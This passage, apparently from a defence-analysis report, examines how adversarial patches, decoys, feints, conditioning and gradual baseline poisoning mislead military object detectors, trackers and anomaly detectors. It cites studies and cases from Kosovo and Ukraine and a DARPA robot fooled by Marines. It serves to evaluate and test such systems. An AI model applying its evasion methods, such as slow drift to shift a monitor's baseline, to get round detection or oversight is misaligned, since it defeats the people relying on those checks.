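Woo and Lee's digital results show how much a control can change the interpretation. Their detector scored 56.2 mAP on unaltered pictures, 20.0 with a random patch on each roof and 6.0 with the optimised patch. The random patch alone thus produced 36.2 of the 50.2 points lost with the optimised one, yet Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the optimised patterns. Their confidence measurements support that claim better, because the random patch lowered confidence by 29 per cent and the optimised patch lowered it by 73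 per cent.

Woo and Lee also report a physical test on three real cars, with sheets of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roofs. Confidence scores for the cars were 20 to 34 per cent of their usual level from 40 metres up, and 21 to 75 per cent from 60 metres. Strips around the car, which had lowered confidence most in the digital test, worked less well in the physical one. These are among the strongest results for full-size vehicles, but Woo and Lee give no figures for a plain or random printed sheet, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the pattern. Their table of physical results cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new.

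A control can also strengthen the case for an attack. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns that resemble the angular camouflage some armies wear. A program optimises the arrangement of the colour patches but must keep to a fixed palette. The controls used the same colours in random arrangements. On the clothes of computer-generated people, a detector scored 70 with one random arrangement and 26 with the optimised one, a difference that must come from the arrangement. Changing the palette removed most of the effect, so faded or dirty cloth might weaken it too. Nobody has yet printed these patterns for a physical test.

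### The printed-decal study of September 2026

Shrestha and colleagues rendered aerial views of a simulated city, optimised decals on seven vehicles and tested them on three others, a box truck and two pickups. Each decal was two metres square. They compared every attack with a control, an ordinary cargo design of the same size in the same place. The 2,534 test views ranged from 19 to 63 metres in altitude, with viewing angles from straight down to 70 degrees off vertical.

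The researchers counted an attack as successful if a model found the vehicle without the decal but not with it. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each of four detectors. One decal used a generic set of colours, and the other used only colours that the researchers' printer could reproduce.

| Detector | Ordinary design (control) | Optimised, generic colours | Optimised, printer's colours | Largest excess over control |
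|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| FCOS | 4.9 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| YOLOv8n | 3.7 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 2.6 |

No optimised decal beat the ordinary design by more than 2.6 percentage points. The margin was under two points even for RetinaNet, which the researchers had full access to while optimising. For three of the four detectors, the ordinary design accounts for more than half of the apparent success. For FCOS and the printer's colours, it accounts for 4.9 of the 5.3 per cent.

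Segmentation models were easier to fool. SegFormer-B0 lost 12.7 per cent of the vehicles with the printable decal and 0.1 per cent with the control. Another model lost 76.8 per cent with the decal and 17.3 per cent with the control, but it had found only about a quarter of the vehicles to begin with. A third model, which searches for whatever a user describes in words, missed one in three of the vehicles it had found as "a car" when they carried the ordinary cargo design.

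Decals sometimes helped the model. SegFormer-B0 often missed much of the box truck's large, featureless roof. A plain grey square on the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96 per cent of views, apparently because any object there made the roof look more like part of a vehicle.

The average for SegFormer-B0 also obscures a steep decline with altitude. From almost directly above, the printable decal succeeded in 69 per cent of views between 19 and 30 metres, 18 per cent between 30 and 40, 7 per cent between 40 and 50, and 4 per cent above that. Across all altitudes, success fell from 29 per cent within 10 degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The control stayed near zero throughout, so the decline is specific to the optimised pattern. Each altitude band contains only 55 to 68 views of three vehicles, so the exact figures are uncertain. The four detectors showed no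 clear trend with angle, perhaps because the decals had little effect on them at any angle.

Shrestha and colleagues then printed the decal at small scale and photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without it. A scale model photographed from a proportionally shorter distance fills as many pixels as the real vehicle would. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 corresponded to altitudes within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21 pairs, both with and without the decal.

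The decal failed in all 21 physical attempts, but its true success rate could still be above zero. A decal that worked 13.3 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of failing 21 times in a row (0.867^21 ≈ 0.05), so the researchers report 13.3 per cent as an upper bound with 95 per cent confidence. The comparable rate in their simulation was 12.1 per cent, which is below that bound, so the physical test does not establish that printing weakened the attack.

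Even this bound may be too low. Like RAND's 3.3 seconds, it assumes independent attempts, but the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If all the photographs from one position succeed or fail together, there were effectively seven attempts, and the same calculation gives a bound of 35 per cent. The confidence scores suggest some clustering by position, since the decal lowered the average score by 0.15 at one position and by at most 0.011 at the other six.

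The decal succeeded once, in one of the three pairs the researchers left out because the camera was closer than in any simulated view. The vehicle's score fell from 0.57 to 0.36. This fits the decline with altitude, but one success is not enough to estimate a rate.

Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors, where the paint, the air and the drone's movement all differ. They estimate that testers would need about a hundred usable pairs of photographs to distinguish a rate of 12 per cent from zero. If a full-size test produced misses, the testers would have to photograph the ordinary cargo design on the same vehicle, from the same positions, before they could attribute the misses to the pattern.

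## Decoys and the cost of false positives

A net or a printed decal has to make a detector miss something, whereas a decoy has to produce a false positive, which can lead the enemy to waste missiles, money and time.

### What a decoy has to reproduce

A decoy imitates the signs of a more valuable object, and those signs differ from sensor to sensor. A camera records shape, proportions and shadow, and a heat sensor records a warm engine. A radar measures the echo, and a radio receiver picks up the crew's transmissions. A wooden launcher may therefore pass as real on a daylight camera but not on a heat sensor.

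Some decoys don't need to look like the real thing. *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine* (Gluck, 2022) reports that Russia's Iskander missiles release small devices in flight that emit radio signals to confuse radars and heat to attract interceptors. To fool a detection model, a decoy must reproduce the features that raise the model's score, which may differ from those a person checks. An analyst may count a launcher's axles and notice that one is missing, while a model that learned to recognize launchers mainly by the box of tubes on the back may still give the decoy a high score. A careful replica in unfamiliar paint could instead fool the analyst but not the model.

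A disguise is the reverse of a decoy because it makes a real threat look harmless. An attack boat dressed as a pleasure craft, for example, is meant to cause a false negative. A third case involves no deceiver. In *Attacking Fielded Forces*, Haun (2019) describes a long metal building that he bombed in Kosovo in 1999 as an American pilot. Muddy tracks led to it from fresh earth banks like those that protected Serbian tanks, so he inferred that armour was inside. When he returned in 2010, a witness confirmed that the banks were military, but Haun found no support for his inference about the building.

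Testers need to count false positives caused by ordinary objects separately from those caused by decoys. The landscape determines roughly how often a detector mistakes a barn for a target, but an enemy who learns that one kind of plastic launcher fools the detector can buy a hundred more. To measure how much the plastic launcher's design contributes to the deception, testers could use a stack of crates as the matched control.

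Armies use decoys to make the enemy believe something, such as that a rocket battery is still in the north, or to use up the enemy's weapons or attention. The second use can work even if nobody believes the decoy for long, because an analyst may still need ten minutes to reject a plastic tank. Zhang and colleagues point out that enough false positives could overwhelm the people who check a system's reports and force them to ignore the system. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, proposes judging decoys by their profitability, meaning whether the enemy spends more on attacking a decoy than the deceiver spent on it, and whether the deception gives the deceiver more freedom to act. Maurin fought in Ukraine and founded a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

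### Twenty launchers and sixty decoys

Suppose an army has 20 real rocket launchers and sets out 60 decoys. The enemy's detector finds 90 per cent of the real ones, which is 18. If it also flags half the decoys, it produces 48 alerts, of which 18 are for real launchers. If it flags only a tenth of the decoys, it produces 24 alerts, of which 18 are for real launchers.

The enemy cannot tell the alerts apart and fires one missile at each until the missiles run out. Every missile destroys what it hits. The table gives the average results, along with the time analysts would need to check all the alerts at ten minutes each.

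| | Detector accepts half the decoys | Detector accepts a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 48 | 24 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 37.5% | 75% |
| Real launchers destroyed with 12 missiles | 4.5 | 9 |
| Real launchers destroyed with 24 missiles | 9 | 18 |
| Real launchers destroyed with 48 missiles | 18 | 18 |
| Time to check every alert | 8 hours | 4 hours |

Both detectors have the same recall, and on test images without decoys they could have the same mAP. An enemy with 48 missiles would destroy the same number of launchers with either detector, but would use twice as many missiles with the worse one. With 24 missiles or fewer, the better detector doubles the number of launchers destroyed.

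Analysts' time is limited in the same way. If the launchers will move in four hours, one analyst can check 24 alerts before then. With the worse detector, those 24 alerts are half the list and include nine real launchers on average. With the better detector, the analyst can check the whole list and find all 18.

Raising the threshold doesn't always help. Suppose a higher threshold makes the first detector accept a tenth of the decoys instead of half, but also reduces the real launchers it finds from 18 to 12. There are now 18 alerts, 12 of them real. An enemy with 12 missiles destroys 8 launchers on average instead of 4.5. An enemy with 48 missiles destroys 12 instead of 18. The best threshold therefore depends on how many missiles are left, which no score on a set of images reflects.

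The deceiver spends less on decoys than the enemy wastes on attacking them, even if the enemy has a good detector. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and a decoy $10,000, so that all 60 decoys cost $600,000. If the enemy attacks every alert, it wastes 30 missiles ($30 million) on decoys with the worse detector and six ($6 million) with the better one. The two sides break even only if the detector mistakes one decoy in a hundred for a launcher. These figures leave out the value of the launchers and of whatever else the missiles could have hit. The better detector does make deception more expensive, because the deceiver would need 300 decoys instead of 60 to produce 30 false alerts.

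The example treats each decoy as a separate chance to fool the detector. But sixty decoys from one factory look much the same, so a detector may accept nearly all of them as real, or nearly none. If it accepts them all, only 18 of 78 alerts are real. An average acceptance rate of one half could come from two designs, one that always fools the detector and one that never does, and an enemy who learned this would stop buying the second. Testers should report results for each design as well as the average.

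### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to force its troops out of Kosovo. Pilots often had to tell tanks from dummies. One of them, Haun, flew above 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres) to avoid ground fire and searched with the naked eye and 20-power binoculars. He saw more decoys as the war went on.

How much the bombing destroyed is still in dispute. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) lists the rival figures:

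| Source | Tanks | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

Some of these sources counted different things. Newsweek's figures came from a draft by a team that looked for wrecks in July 1999, after Serbian forces had removed whatever they could repair. *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) reports that the team found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which pilots would have reported as tanks. NATO's 93 were vehicles hit. Analysts accepted a hit only if a second source, such as cockpit video, supported the pilot's report, and they rejected about half the reports. Haun writes that 26 of the 93 were total losses and the other 67 were severely damaged.

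The Independent's *Liberation Of Kosovo* describes a 400-mile trip through heavily bombed areas just after the war, on which its reporter saw only a handful of damaged military vehicles. This fits both the Serbian account and NATO's explanation that the Serbs had cleared the wrecks away.

Decoys explain little of the disagreement, going by NATO's figures. *True Blue* gives 25 decoys among 1,102 confirmed strikes, or 2.3 per cent. The Independent reported that NATO also classed nine of the pilots' claimed tank hits as decoys. In a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a critic of the Air Force put the number of claimed tank hits at 181, which would make the decoys 5 per cent. By contrast, The Irish Times quoted Newsweek as saying that the bombs "blew up hundreds of cars, trucks and decoys".

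The official decoy counts are probably too low. Analysts could count a decoy only if they recognised it as one, and a burning dummy may look like a burning tank on cockpit video. The rejected reports may include more decoys. *True Blue* was written by someone who had also advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign. Some of the errors did not involve decoys. The critic's letter quotes the survey team's view that pilots had probably mistaken many trucks and civilian vehicles for armour.

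According to the same letter, NATO used 956 weapons for the 181 claimed tank hits, or about five per claim. At that rate, the 25 known decoys would have drawn about 130 weapons, most of them unguided bombs, which are much cheaper than the missiles in the launcher example.

Haun objects to judging the campaign by the number of tanks destroyed. Serbian troops hid their armour and drove from village to village in stolen civilian cars, which NATO's rules barred pilots from attacking. This disguise may have helped the Serbian campaign more than the decoys did.

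### Wooden and inflatable weapons in Ukraine

In 2022 Ukraine built wooden copies of HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald, Russian drones filmed the copies and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea. The copies drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks. The drones probably used daylight cameras, and the report does not mention recognition software, so the decoys probably fooled human observers.

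The figure of ten missiles comes from an anonymous Ukrainian official, who had reason to advertise the success. It has some indirect support. The United States had sent 16 launchers and said all were intact, while Russia kept announcing that it had destroyed some. "They've claimed to have hit more HIMARS than we have even sent," an American diplomat said. Russian crews may have believed they were hitting real launchers, but Russian officials could also have invented the claims.

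Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, reports that Russia has imported decoy aircraft, tanks, air-defence systems and rocket launchers worth about €110 million, mostly from China. The customs code shows that they were made of plastic sheeting. Brüggmann adds that the best of them imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and can deceive radar, and that Russia uses decoys to attract Ukrainian drones. The import figures don't show how many drones the decoys have drawn.

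A decoy can also protect one particular weapon. In Defense Express's *Russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026), a spokesman for Ukraine's 42nd Brigade says that Russian troops leave a dummy launcher in plain view near a well-hidden real one. When the real weapon fires, Ukrainian drone operators search the area and may stop at the first launcher they see. In another case, Russian troops made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired, while the working tank stood in a better-camouflaged shelter nearby.

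In this case, human observers watching drone video recognised that the launcher was a dummy. Public reports over-represent decoys that fail in this way, because an army that is still fooled by a decoy doesn't know to report it. If Russian troops usually put dummies close to real weapons, an operator who recognises a dummy also learns where to look for the real ones. A detector that deleted decoys from its alerts would deprive the operator of that clue.

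### Decoy drones

Since 2024, Russia has mixed unarmed drones into its long-range attacks on Ukraine. Maurin describes two types, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves back towards their source and makes the drone's echo resemble that of an armed Shahed. This echo can mislead both the air-defence crews who rely on the radar and any software that sorts its tracks for them.

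Maurin puts the price of such a decoy below $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. A crew that fires a $1 million missile at a $10,000 decoy spends a hundred times what Russia spent. Ukraine has since developed cheap interceptor drones, such as the $2,500 Sting, so a defender can use four of them on a $10,000 decoy without spending more than the attacker. But an armed drone may still get past while the crew is chasing the decoy.

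Maurin cites media reports that decoys made up half of the drones in these attacks. That share has probably fallen. Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 with propellers in October 2026, according to *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* (Rushton, 2026). If all the decoys had propellers, they could have made up half the total only if nearly every propeller drone was a decoy. According to h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026), 1,126 of about 1,960 drones between 22 and 28 November were jet-powered Shaheds. Decoys therefore made up at most 43 per cent that week, and probably much less, since the remainder also included ordinary Shaheds.

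Decoys also distort statistics on air defence. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, compares that figure with 91 per cent for all other drones, a group that includes decoys. Suppose the group consisted of 400 armed drones and 400 decoys, and 72 of the 800 got through. The overall rate would be 91 per cent, but the defenders could have stopped anywhere from 82 per cent of the armed drones, if all 72 were armed, to every one of them, if all 72 were decoys. Each decoy shot down raises the overall rate, even though decoys are meant to draw fire. The weekly totals in Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), *A war of drones*, also combine decoys with armed drones.

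Defenders could train software to recognise a Gerbera and let it pass, but Russia has made this riskier. Rushton reports that a larger version, the Gerbera-2, carries a 25-kilogram warhead and can fly 1,200 kilometres. An armed drone's resemblance to a known decoy disguises it best from defenders who have learned to ignore the decoys. Software that correctly identifies the type might still let a warhead through. The new drone's size may help to identify it, but only if the sensor can measure a three-metre wingspan accurately enough.

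### The dummy soldiers of November 2026

In early November 2026, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ published footage from Russian-occupied territory of mannequins in military clothing, placed in improvised roadside positions to imitate mobile air-defence teams. The channel's analysts called this "likely an attempt to counter AI-powered drones" that find and attack targets by themselves, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026).

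A mannequin in uniform could plausibly fool a detector because it has the outline and clothing that the detector learns to associate with a soldier. A person might get suspicious after watching it stand still for a few minutes, but a detector that scores one frame at a time would not register the lack of movement. Even so, Militarnyi reports no case of a drone attacking a mannequin, and *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) says only that AI systems "could" make the mistake.

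Ukraine had attacked real air-defence teams in May, so the mannequins may also have been meant to draw drones away from them. Or they may have been meant to protect the trucks on the road by making it look well defended, so that drone pilots would avoid it. A test that counted only attacks on mannequins would record this second result as a failure. Designing a fair test would require knowing whether the Russians wanted the drones to attack or to stay away.

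### Can a machine tell a decoy from the real thing?

None of these cases documents a decoy that fooled a learned detector. Maurin argues that deception should now target the automated chain from sensor to decision, but calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He expects a new decoy to work best when it first appears, because a model trained on confirmed examples can learn to label it as a fake.

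Most research on attacks, including the TNO and decal studies, concerns hiding, so it offers little help with decoys. Zhang and colleagues wrote that an enemy could hide real objects or create false ones, but they studied only hiding and left "the option of deception for future work". They concluded that attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, but that conclusion therefore does not cover decoys. A digital patch caused false reports in the Humvee pictures, which hints at the danger.

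The lack of research goes back at least to 2003. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, quote a RAND report from that year that found "relatively little scientific literature on military deception" of any kind. A shortage of suitable images may be part of the reason decoys are tested less than hiding today. A test of hiding needs pictures of real vehicles, which are plentiful, but a test of decoys needs labelled pictures of current decoys, which armies have good reason not to share.

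*When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) describes the closest experiment, on how a shore installation could recognise a disguised uncrewed attack boat among ordinary traffic. Adversarial patches on the hull made the camera system miss the boat in up to 29 per cent of attempts, but never made it label the boat as harmless. A physical disguise could get past both the camera and a radar check that only confirms a vessel is there.

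Reifschneider's remedy was to compare what a boat looks like with how it moves. He combined recorded tracks of harmless vessels with simulated attack runs. One check measured how fast a vessel was closing in on the installation. It flagged 94 to 95 per cent of boats that looked recreational and headed straight for the installation at 15 to 20 knots from within four nautical miles. A check of speed alone flagged 12 per cent of them. When either check could raise an alarm, the false-alarm rate was 4.9 per cent for all harmless traffic and 12.3 per cent for recreational boats.

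Those rates would still produce mostly false alarms in a busy harbour. If one disguised attacker approaches among 100 real pleasure boats, the system will probably catch it, but will also flag about 12 of the others. Only one alert in 13 is then real, a lower share than the worse detector achieved in the launcher example. The experiment also tested disguises, not decoys, and its method depends on movement, which a plastic launcher in a field doesn't have. Moving decoys belong in the same category as feints, and detecting a stationary one may require a second sensor.

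### Pictures of launchers that do not exist

A deceiver may not need a physical decoy. Meier (2025), in *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces*, a report for the Swiss defence technology agency armasuisse, discusses computer-generated photographs of HIMARS launchers. An army could use them to suggest that launchers were at a certain place, or that it had more of them than it did. Meier cites a 2024 study by Mathys and colleagues that explored this as a hypothetical scenario.

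Generated images of vehicles often contain mistakes that a careful analyst would notice, such as the wrong number of axles. Meier notes that guiding the image generator with the outlines of a real vehicle makes such mistakes less likely. An enemy drone flying over an empty field won't record the fake vehicles, so the deceiver must get the false image to the enemy another way, such as through social media or, in one of Meier's scenarios, by hacking a commercial supplier of satellite images.

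Meier's other idea is to flood a conduit with images. If an analyst needs ten minutes for each picture, a thousand pictures take 167 hours to check, and each additional one takes the deceiver very little effort. In March 2025, Meier judged that producing realistic images in large quantities was still very difficult, because a person had to check their quality. If software could do that checking, the defender would also need software to sort the images.

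Such a flood could also hide something real. Meier gives the example of a leaked photograph that reveals where an air-defence system stands. The system's owner cannot withdraw the photograph, but can hide it among hundreds of false ones. A filter that rejects 99 per cent of the false images would save analysts most of the work, but if it also rejected the genuine photograph, it would help the owner hide the system.

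## Feints, ruses and deception over time

Tests of nets, patches and decoys usually score a detector one image at a time, but an army can deceive its enemy over several days without causing any detection errors. The U.S. Army's *Deception in Operations*, a chapter from an older field manual, describes how a unit can withdraw while pretending to prepare an attack. By day, its vehicles should drive openly only towards the front, and those going to the rear should hide among supply convoys or wait for darkness. Suppose a drone films the road in daylight and its detector counts 30 trucks heading forward, while 50 leave at night. The detector has correctly labelled every truck in the video, but anyone who adds up its reports will conclude that the unit is growing.

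Three kinds of software that work with sequences can fail in ways that a set of separate images cannot reveal. A tracker joins detections of the same object in successive frames into a path. An activity recogniser labels what people or vehicles are doing over seconds or minutes, such as digging or loading. An anomaly detector learns what is usual in a place and raises an alert when something differs.

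Recorded video also can't respond to the system under test. If a drone's software would have turned north to follow a column of tanks, footage from a drone that flew straight on doesn't show what the software would have missed in the south. Deceivers often want to provoke this kind of reaction, so testing for it requires a simulator or a live exercise.

### What counts as a feint, a demonstration or a ruse?

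A feint is an attack meant to mislead the enemy about the main attack. Suppose two companies attack a village, fight for an hour and withdraw. For most of that hour, the feint may look the same from the air as a real attempt to take the village. If the defence collapses, the commander may send reinforcements and make it the main attack. An activity recogniser that labels the event "attack" is right either way. Engineers cannot easily train it to use the label "feint", because the difference lies in the commander's plan, which they learn afterwards, if at all.

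A feint does harm by changing where the sensors go. Suppose a drone watches two river crossings, alternating between them every ten minutes. It will be there for part of any crossing that takes a column 15 minutes. If a feint at the northern crossing makes the software keep the drone there for an hour, the column can cross in the south unseen, even though the detector's mean average precision (mAP) is the same in both cases.

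In American doctrine, a feint involves contact with the enemy, while a demonstration is a show of force without contact. These definitions don't settle which term applies when an unarmed drone flies towards an air-defence battery and the battery shoots at it, since only the battery has made contact. For the software, the term matters less than whether the approach triggers a response. A system that treats every approach as the start of an attack will raise false alarms, and the battery may reveal its position by firing.

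A ruse usually involves deliberately exposing false information to enemy intelligence. During an Army exercise in Germany, soldiers put radio transmitters next to inflatable artillery guns, while the real guns were well hidden elsewhere. In TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*, an officer says the transmitters sent "a signal that we knew the enemy was looking for". An inflatable gun alone is a display, but adding the transmitter makes the arrangement a ruse as well, because it feeds a false signal to the enemy's listening equipment.

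Some ruses exploit a gap in observation. The U.S. Army's older manual suggests moving artillery into position openly, then replacing most of the guns with decoys after dark, while a few real guns stay behind and fire. A drone that identified the guns correctly on Monday evening may find similar shapes in the same places on Tuesday morning. If its tracker carries over Monday's labels, it can record the decoys as guns even if they don't look enough like guns to be classified that way on their own.

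| | Tracker | Activity recogniser | Anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feint | Follows real vehicles away from the main attack | Correctly reports an attack | Raises a justified alert in a less important place |
| Demonstration | Follows real vehicles that stop short | May mistake an approach for an attack | Raises an alert at first, but perhaps not after many repetitions |
| Ruse | May transfer a real gun's label to a decoy | May label staged digging as real preparation | May stay silent if the false signal fits the usual pattern |

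These predictions are based on how the software works. Doctrine describes the tactics but does not measure their effect on any of the three systems. The closest measured result among the cases discussed so far comes from Reifschneider's check of whether a boat moves as its appearance suggests, but that experiment concerned disguise.

### Conditioning: 23 mobilisations and a war

Conditioning means repeating a harmless pattern until the enemy stops responding to it. The U.S. Army's standard example is Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973. Egypt mobilised reservists 23 times before it attacked. The Army's manual adds that one source kept giving Israel dates for the war that passed quietly, so nobody believed the source when the date was right.

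Israel was not taken completely by surprise in 1973. A warning from an Egyptian source reached its leaders in the early hours of 6 October, and they began a general mobilisation that morning, a few hours before the attack. Israeli intelligence had doubted that an attack was coming partly because it thought Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft and missiles. Conditioning by Egypt's 23 mobilisations probably strengthened this belief, but we cannot tell from this case how much they contributed by themselves.

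A simple learning rule shows how software could make a similar mistake. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in n opportunities as

1 / (n + 2)

The estimated chance of an attack is one in three after one mobilisation without an attack, and one in 25, or 4 per cent, after 23. Ignoring the next mobilisation would still be reckless if an unanswered attack did more than 25 times as much harm as a response. The rule also assumes that past cases are a fair sample of future ones, but here the enemy chose them. Egypt could have lowered the estimate further with ten more harmless mobilisations while remaining just as likely to attack.

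The manual's second example is from February 1942, when three large German warships escaped from the French port of Brest. The Germans had jammed British radar at the same time every day, and the operators came to blame the atmosphere, so the jamming caused no alarm on the day of the escape. The U.S. Army's older manual recommends the same method for a withdrawal, with jamming at set hours for long enough beforehand that the enemy ignores it on the day. It also suggests running only some of a unit's surveillance devices at any one time, so that the enemy gets used to silence from the others and won't notice when they leave.

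In these cases the pattern stays the same. The U.S. Army also describes a slower form, in which each change is too small to notice but the total is large. This is a particular risk for an anomaly detector that keeps updating its idea of normal. Many such systems keep a running average:

new baseline = (1 − a) × old baseline + a × today's count

Here a is the learning rate, which sets how much weight the newest day gets. Suppose a is 0.1 and the system counts trucks on a road, starting with a baseline of 10 per day and raising an alert when the count exceeds the baseline by more than 20. An army that suddenly sends 100 trucks sets off the alert. If it instead sends exactly 20 more than the baseline each day, the baseline rises by two trucks per day. After 35 days the baseline is 80, so 100 trucks pass without an alert.

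With a learning rate of 0.02, the army would need 175 days. But the slower system takes longer to adapt to harmless changes. If the harvest adds 40 trucks a day, the faster system raises false alerts for seven days and the slower one for 35. Operators might tire of the false alerts and raise the threshold, which would also help the deceiver. Engineers could add a second comparison with a fixed baseline from a quiet period, though it would also flag every harvest.

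In adversarial machine learning, this is called poisoning, because the deceiver changes what the system learns. The deceiver needs no access to the system's files, only to a road the system monitors. Poisoning can't alter a detector whose learned parameters are fixed, but the same traffic can still mislead the people who set its threshold. The cases from 1942 and 1973 both concern human judgement, so a buyer can't use them to estimate how many days a particular anomaly detector would keep raising alerts. That would require staging the harmless traffic in front of the detector and counting the alerts.

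### Probing: a false call for help near Pokrovsk

Deception can also make an enemy reveal information. On the night of 5 January 2025, Maurin was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian soldiers were due to occupy a trench at the nearby village of Kotlyne the next day, but no one in the command post knew who held it. Maurin pretended to be in the trench and radioed for help, knowing that the Russians were listening.

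Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two figures coming out of a bunker with a third, unarmed person. They began to check the trench. Maurin concluded that Russians held the position, had heard the call and had a prisoner with them. In the fighting that followed, the Ukrainians used similar calls to pretend they held ground while evacuating survivors elsewhere.

The strength of the inference depends on how often the soldiers came out without a call. If they came out once an hour, the chance of seeing them within two minutes of the call by coincidence was about 3 per cent. If they came out every ten minutes, it was about 20 per cent. Maurin does not give this rate, but the soldiers went straight to the trench and searched it, so the call is still the most likely explanation. If nobody had appeared, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the trench could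 have been empty or the Russians could have suspected a trick.

The call resembles a query in a black-box attack. Such an attack may use hundreds of queries, each returning a label or a score, whereas the call was a single query answered by movement on the ground. Soldiers can rarely repeat such a query many times, because the enemy may notice and start giving false answers.

A machine's reactions could give away information in the same way. Suppose a system sends a drone to investigate every unexplained radio signal. An opponent could transmit from several distances to learn roughly how far the system's receivers reach and how quickly it responds. If a munition hits one of two types of decoy, that suggests which type scores higher, although the munition may simply have hit the nearer one. A defender could make the system wait or ignore some signals at random, but it would also respond more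 slowly to real ones.

The reaction at Kotlyne came from people, and Maurin claims no more than that. To find out how much an automated system reveals about itself, testers would need a second team that sees only the system's outward behaviour and tries to work out its range, threshold or priorities. Accuracy scores alone do not measure this, since even a perfectly accurate system could reveal its range every time it reacts.

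### The Marines and the cardboard box

The best-known story about fooling a military sensor with behaviour is in *Four Battlegrounds*, a book by Paul Scharre, an Army veteran and former Pentagon policy analyst. The robot in the story came from Squad X, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to give small units a better picture of their surroundings. According to Business Insider, engineers spent six days improving the system with a team of Marines. At the end, eight Marines put the robot in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected.

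*The AI Battlefield* (2023), a WashU article about a book, reports that Marines easily got past an AI system. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two more hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and another walked up holding branches from a fir tree.

These tricks changed different visual cues. The somersaulting Marines still looked like people but did not move like them, which mattered because the system had learned to detect humans walking, according to HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick*. The box hid the human shape almost completely. The fir branches broke up the outline, but the Marine behind them kept walking. A tracker that followed any moving object might have caught both the box and the tree, but it would also have followed dogs and windblown rubbish.

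The Marines had just spent six days in front of the sensor, so they knew what kind of movement it had learned from. An enemy might not have this partial knowledge of the training data. But the Marines needed no gradients or computing power, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* notes that they found their methods within a day.

The story is anecdotal evidence. It reached the book through a source called "Phil", and the retellings differ on small points, such as whether the somersaults covered 300 metres or 300 yards. None of them includes how often the system detected Marines who walked up normally that day. If it missed half of them too, the box made less difference than it appears. People walking normally on the same route would have been the matched control. The system also predates the book's 2023 publication, so the result is weak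 evidence about the detectors of 2026.

Still, the Marines' rules had some strengths. The Marines succeeded only if they reached the robot, so a brief detection failure at 200 metres was not enough. They could also try anything, including somersaults, which a fixed list of disguises would probably have left out.

### The US Army's plans for drones that deceive

Conditioning and feints have traditionally been expensive because they need soldiers and vehicles, but drones could change this. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reported in October that deception was emerging as a primary task for uncrewed platforms in the Army's new concept of operations. The idea responds to a common complaint among officers. *Train to Lie*, in Small Wars Journal, argues that hiding is no longer enough against so many sensors, and that the Army should train small units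 to deceive.

Some of the equipment is close to service. *Seeing Further, Striking Deeper* (Ballew, 2026) describes the Army's "launched effects", which are drones that aircraft and ground vehicles can release. Some carry weapons, and others carry sensors or electronic warfare equipment. At an exercise in California in July 2026, two of them found and reported a threat and a third struck it. Several can work together in what the Army calls a "wolfpack". A common launcher and control system could reach units as early as the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026.

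Ballew does not mention deception, but it is reasonable to infer that the drones could be used for feints, because they are cheap enough to lose and some carry no weapons. Egypt had to call up reservists to make its preparations look real, whereas an army with such drones could send four of them towards the same river crossing every evening for a month, then send armed ones on the last evening. If the armed and unarmed versions looked alike in flight, correctly detecting the type would not show the defender which evening the drones were armed.

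CSIS's *Why the Army Needs Deception Groups* proposes reviving the "ghost armies" of the Second World War as deception units that would support large ground operations. If such a unit flew drones and recorded how the enemy reacted, a single flight could be both a feint and a probe, and the unit could use what it learned to adjust the next flight.

The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* still describes deception as a way to influence human decisions, with decoys and false radio signals misleading enemy analysts. It is unclear from this how the Army would judge a feint meant to deceive only software. The plans and exercises show interest in drone-led deception, but they do not report how often it has misled an opponent's automated systems. Classified reports may contain these figures.

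### Ruses, perfidy and opponents who break the law

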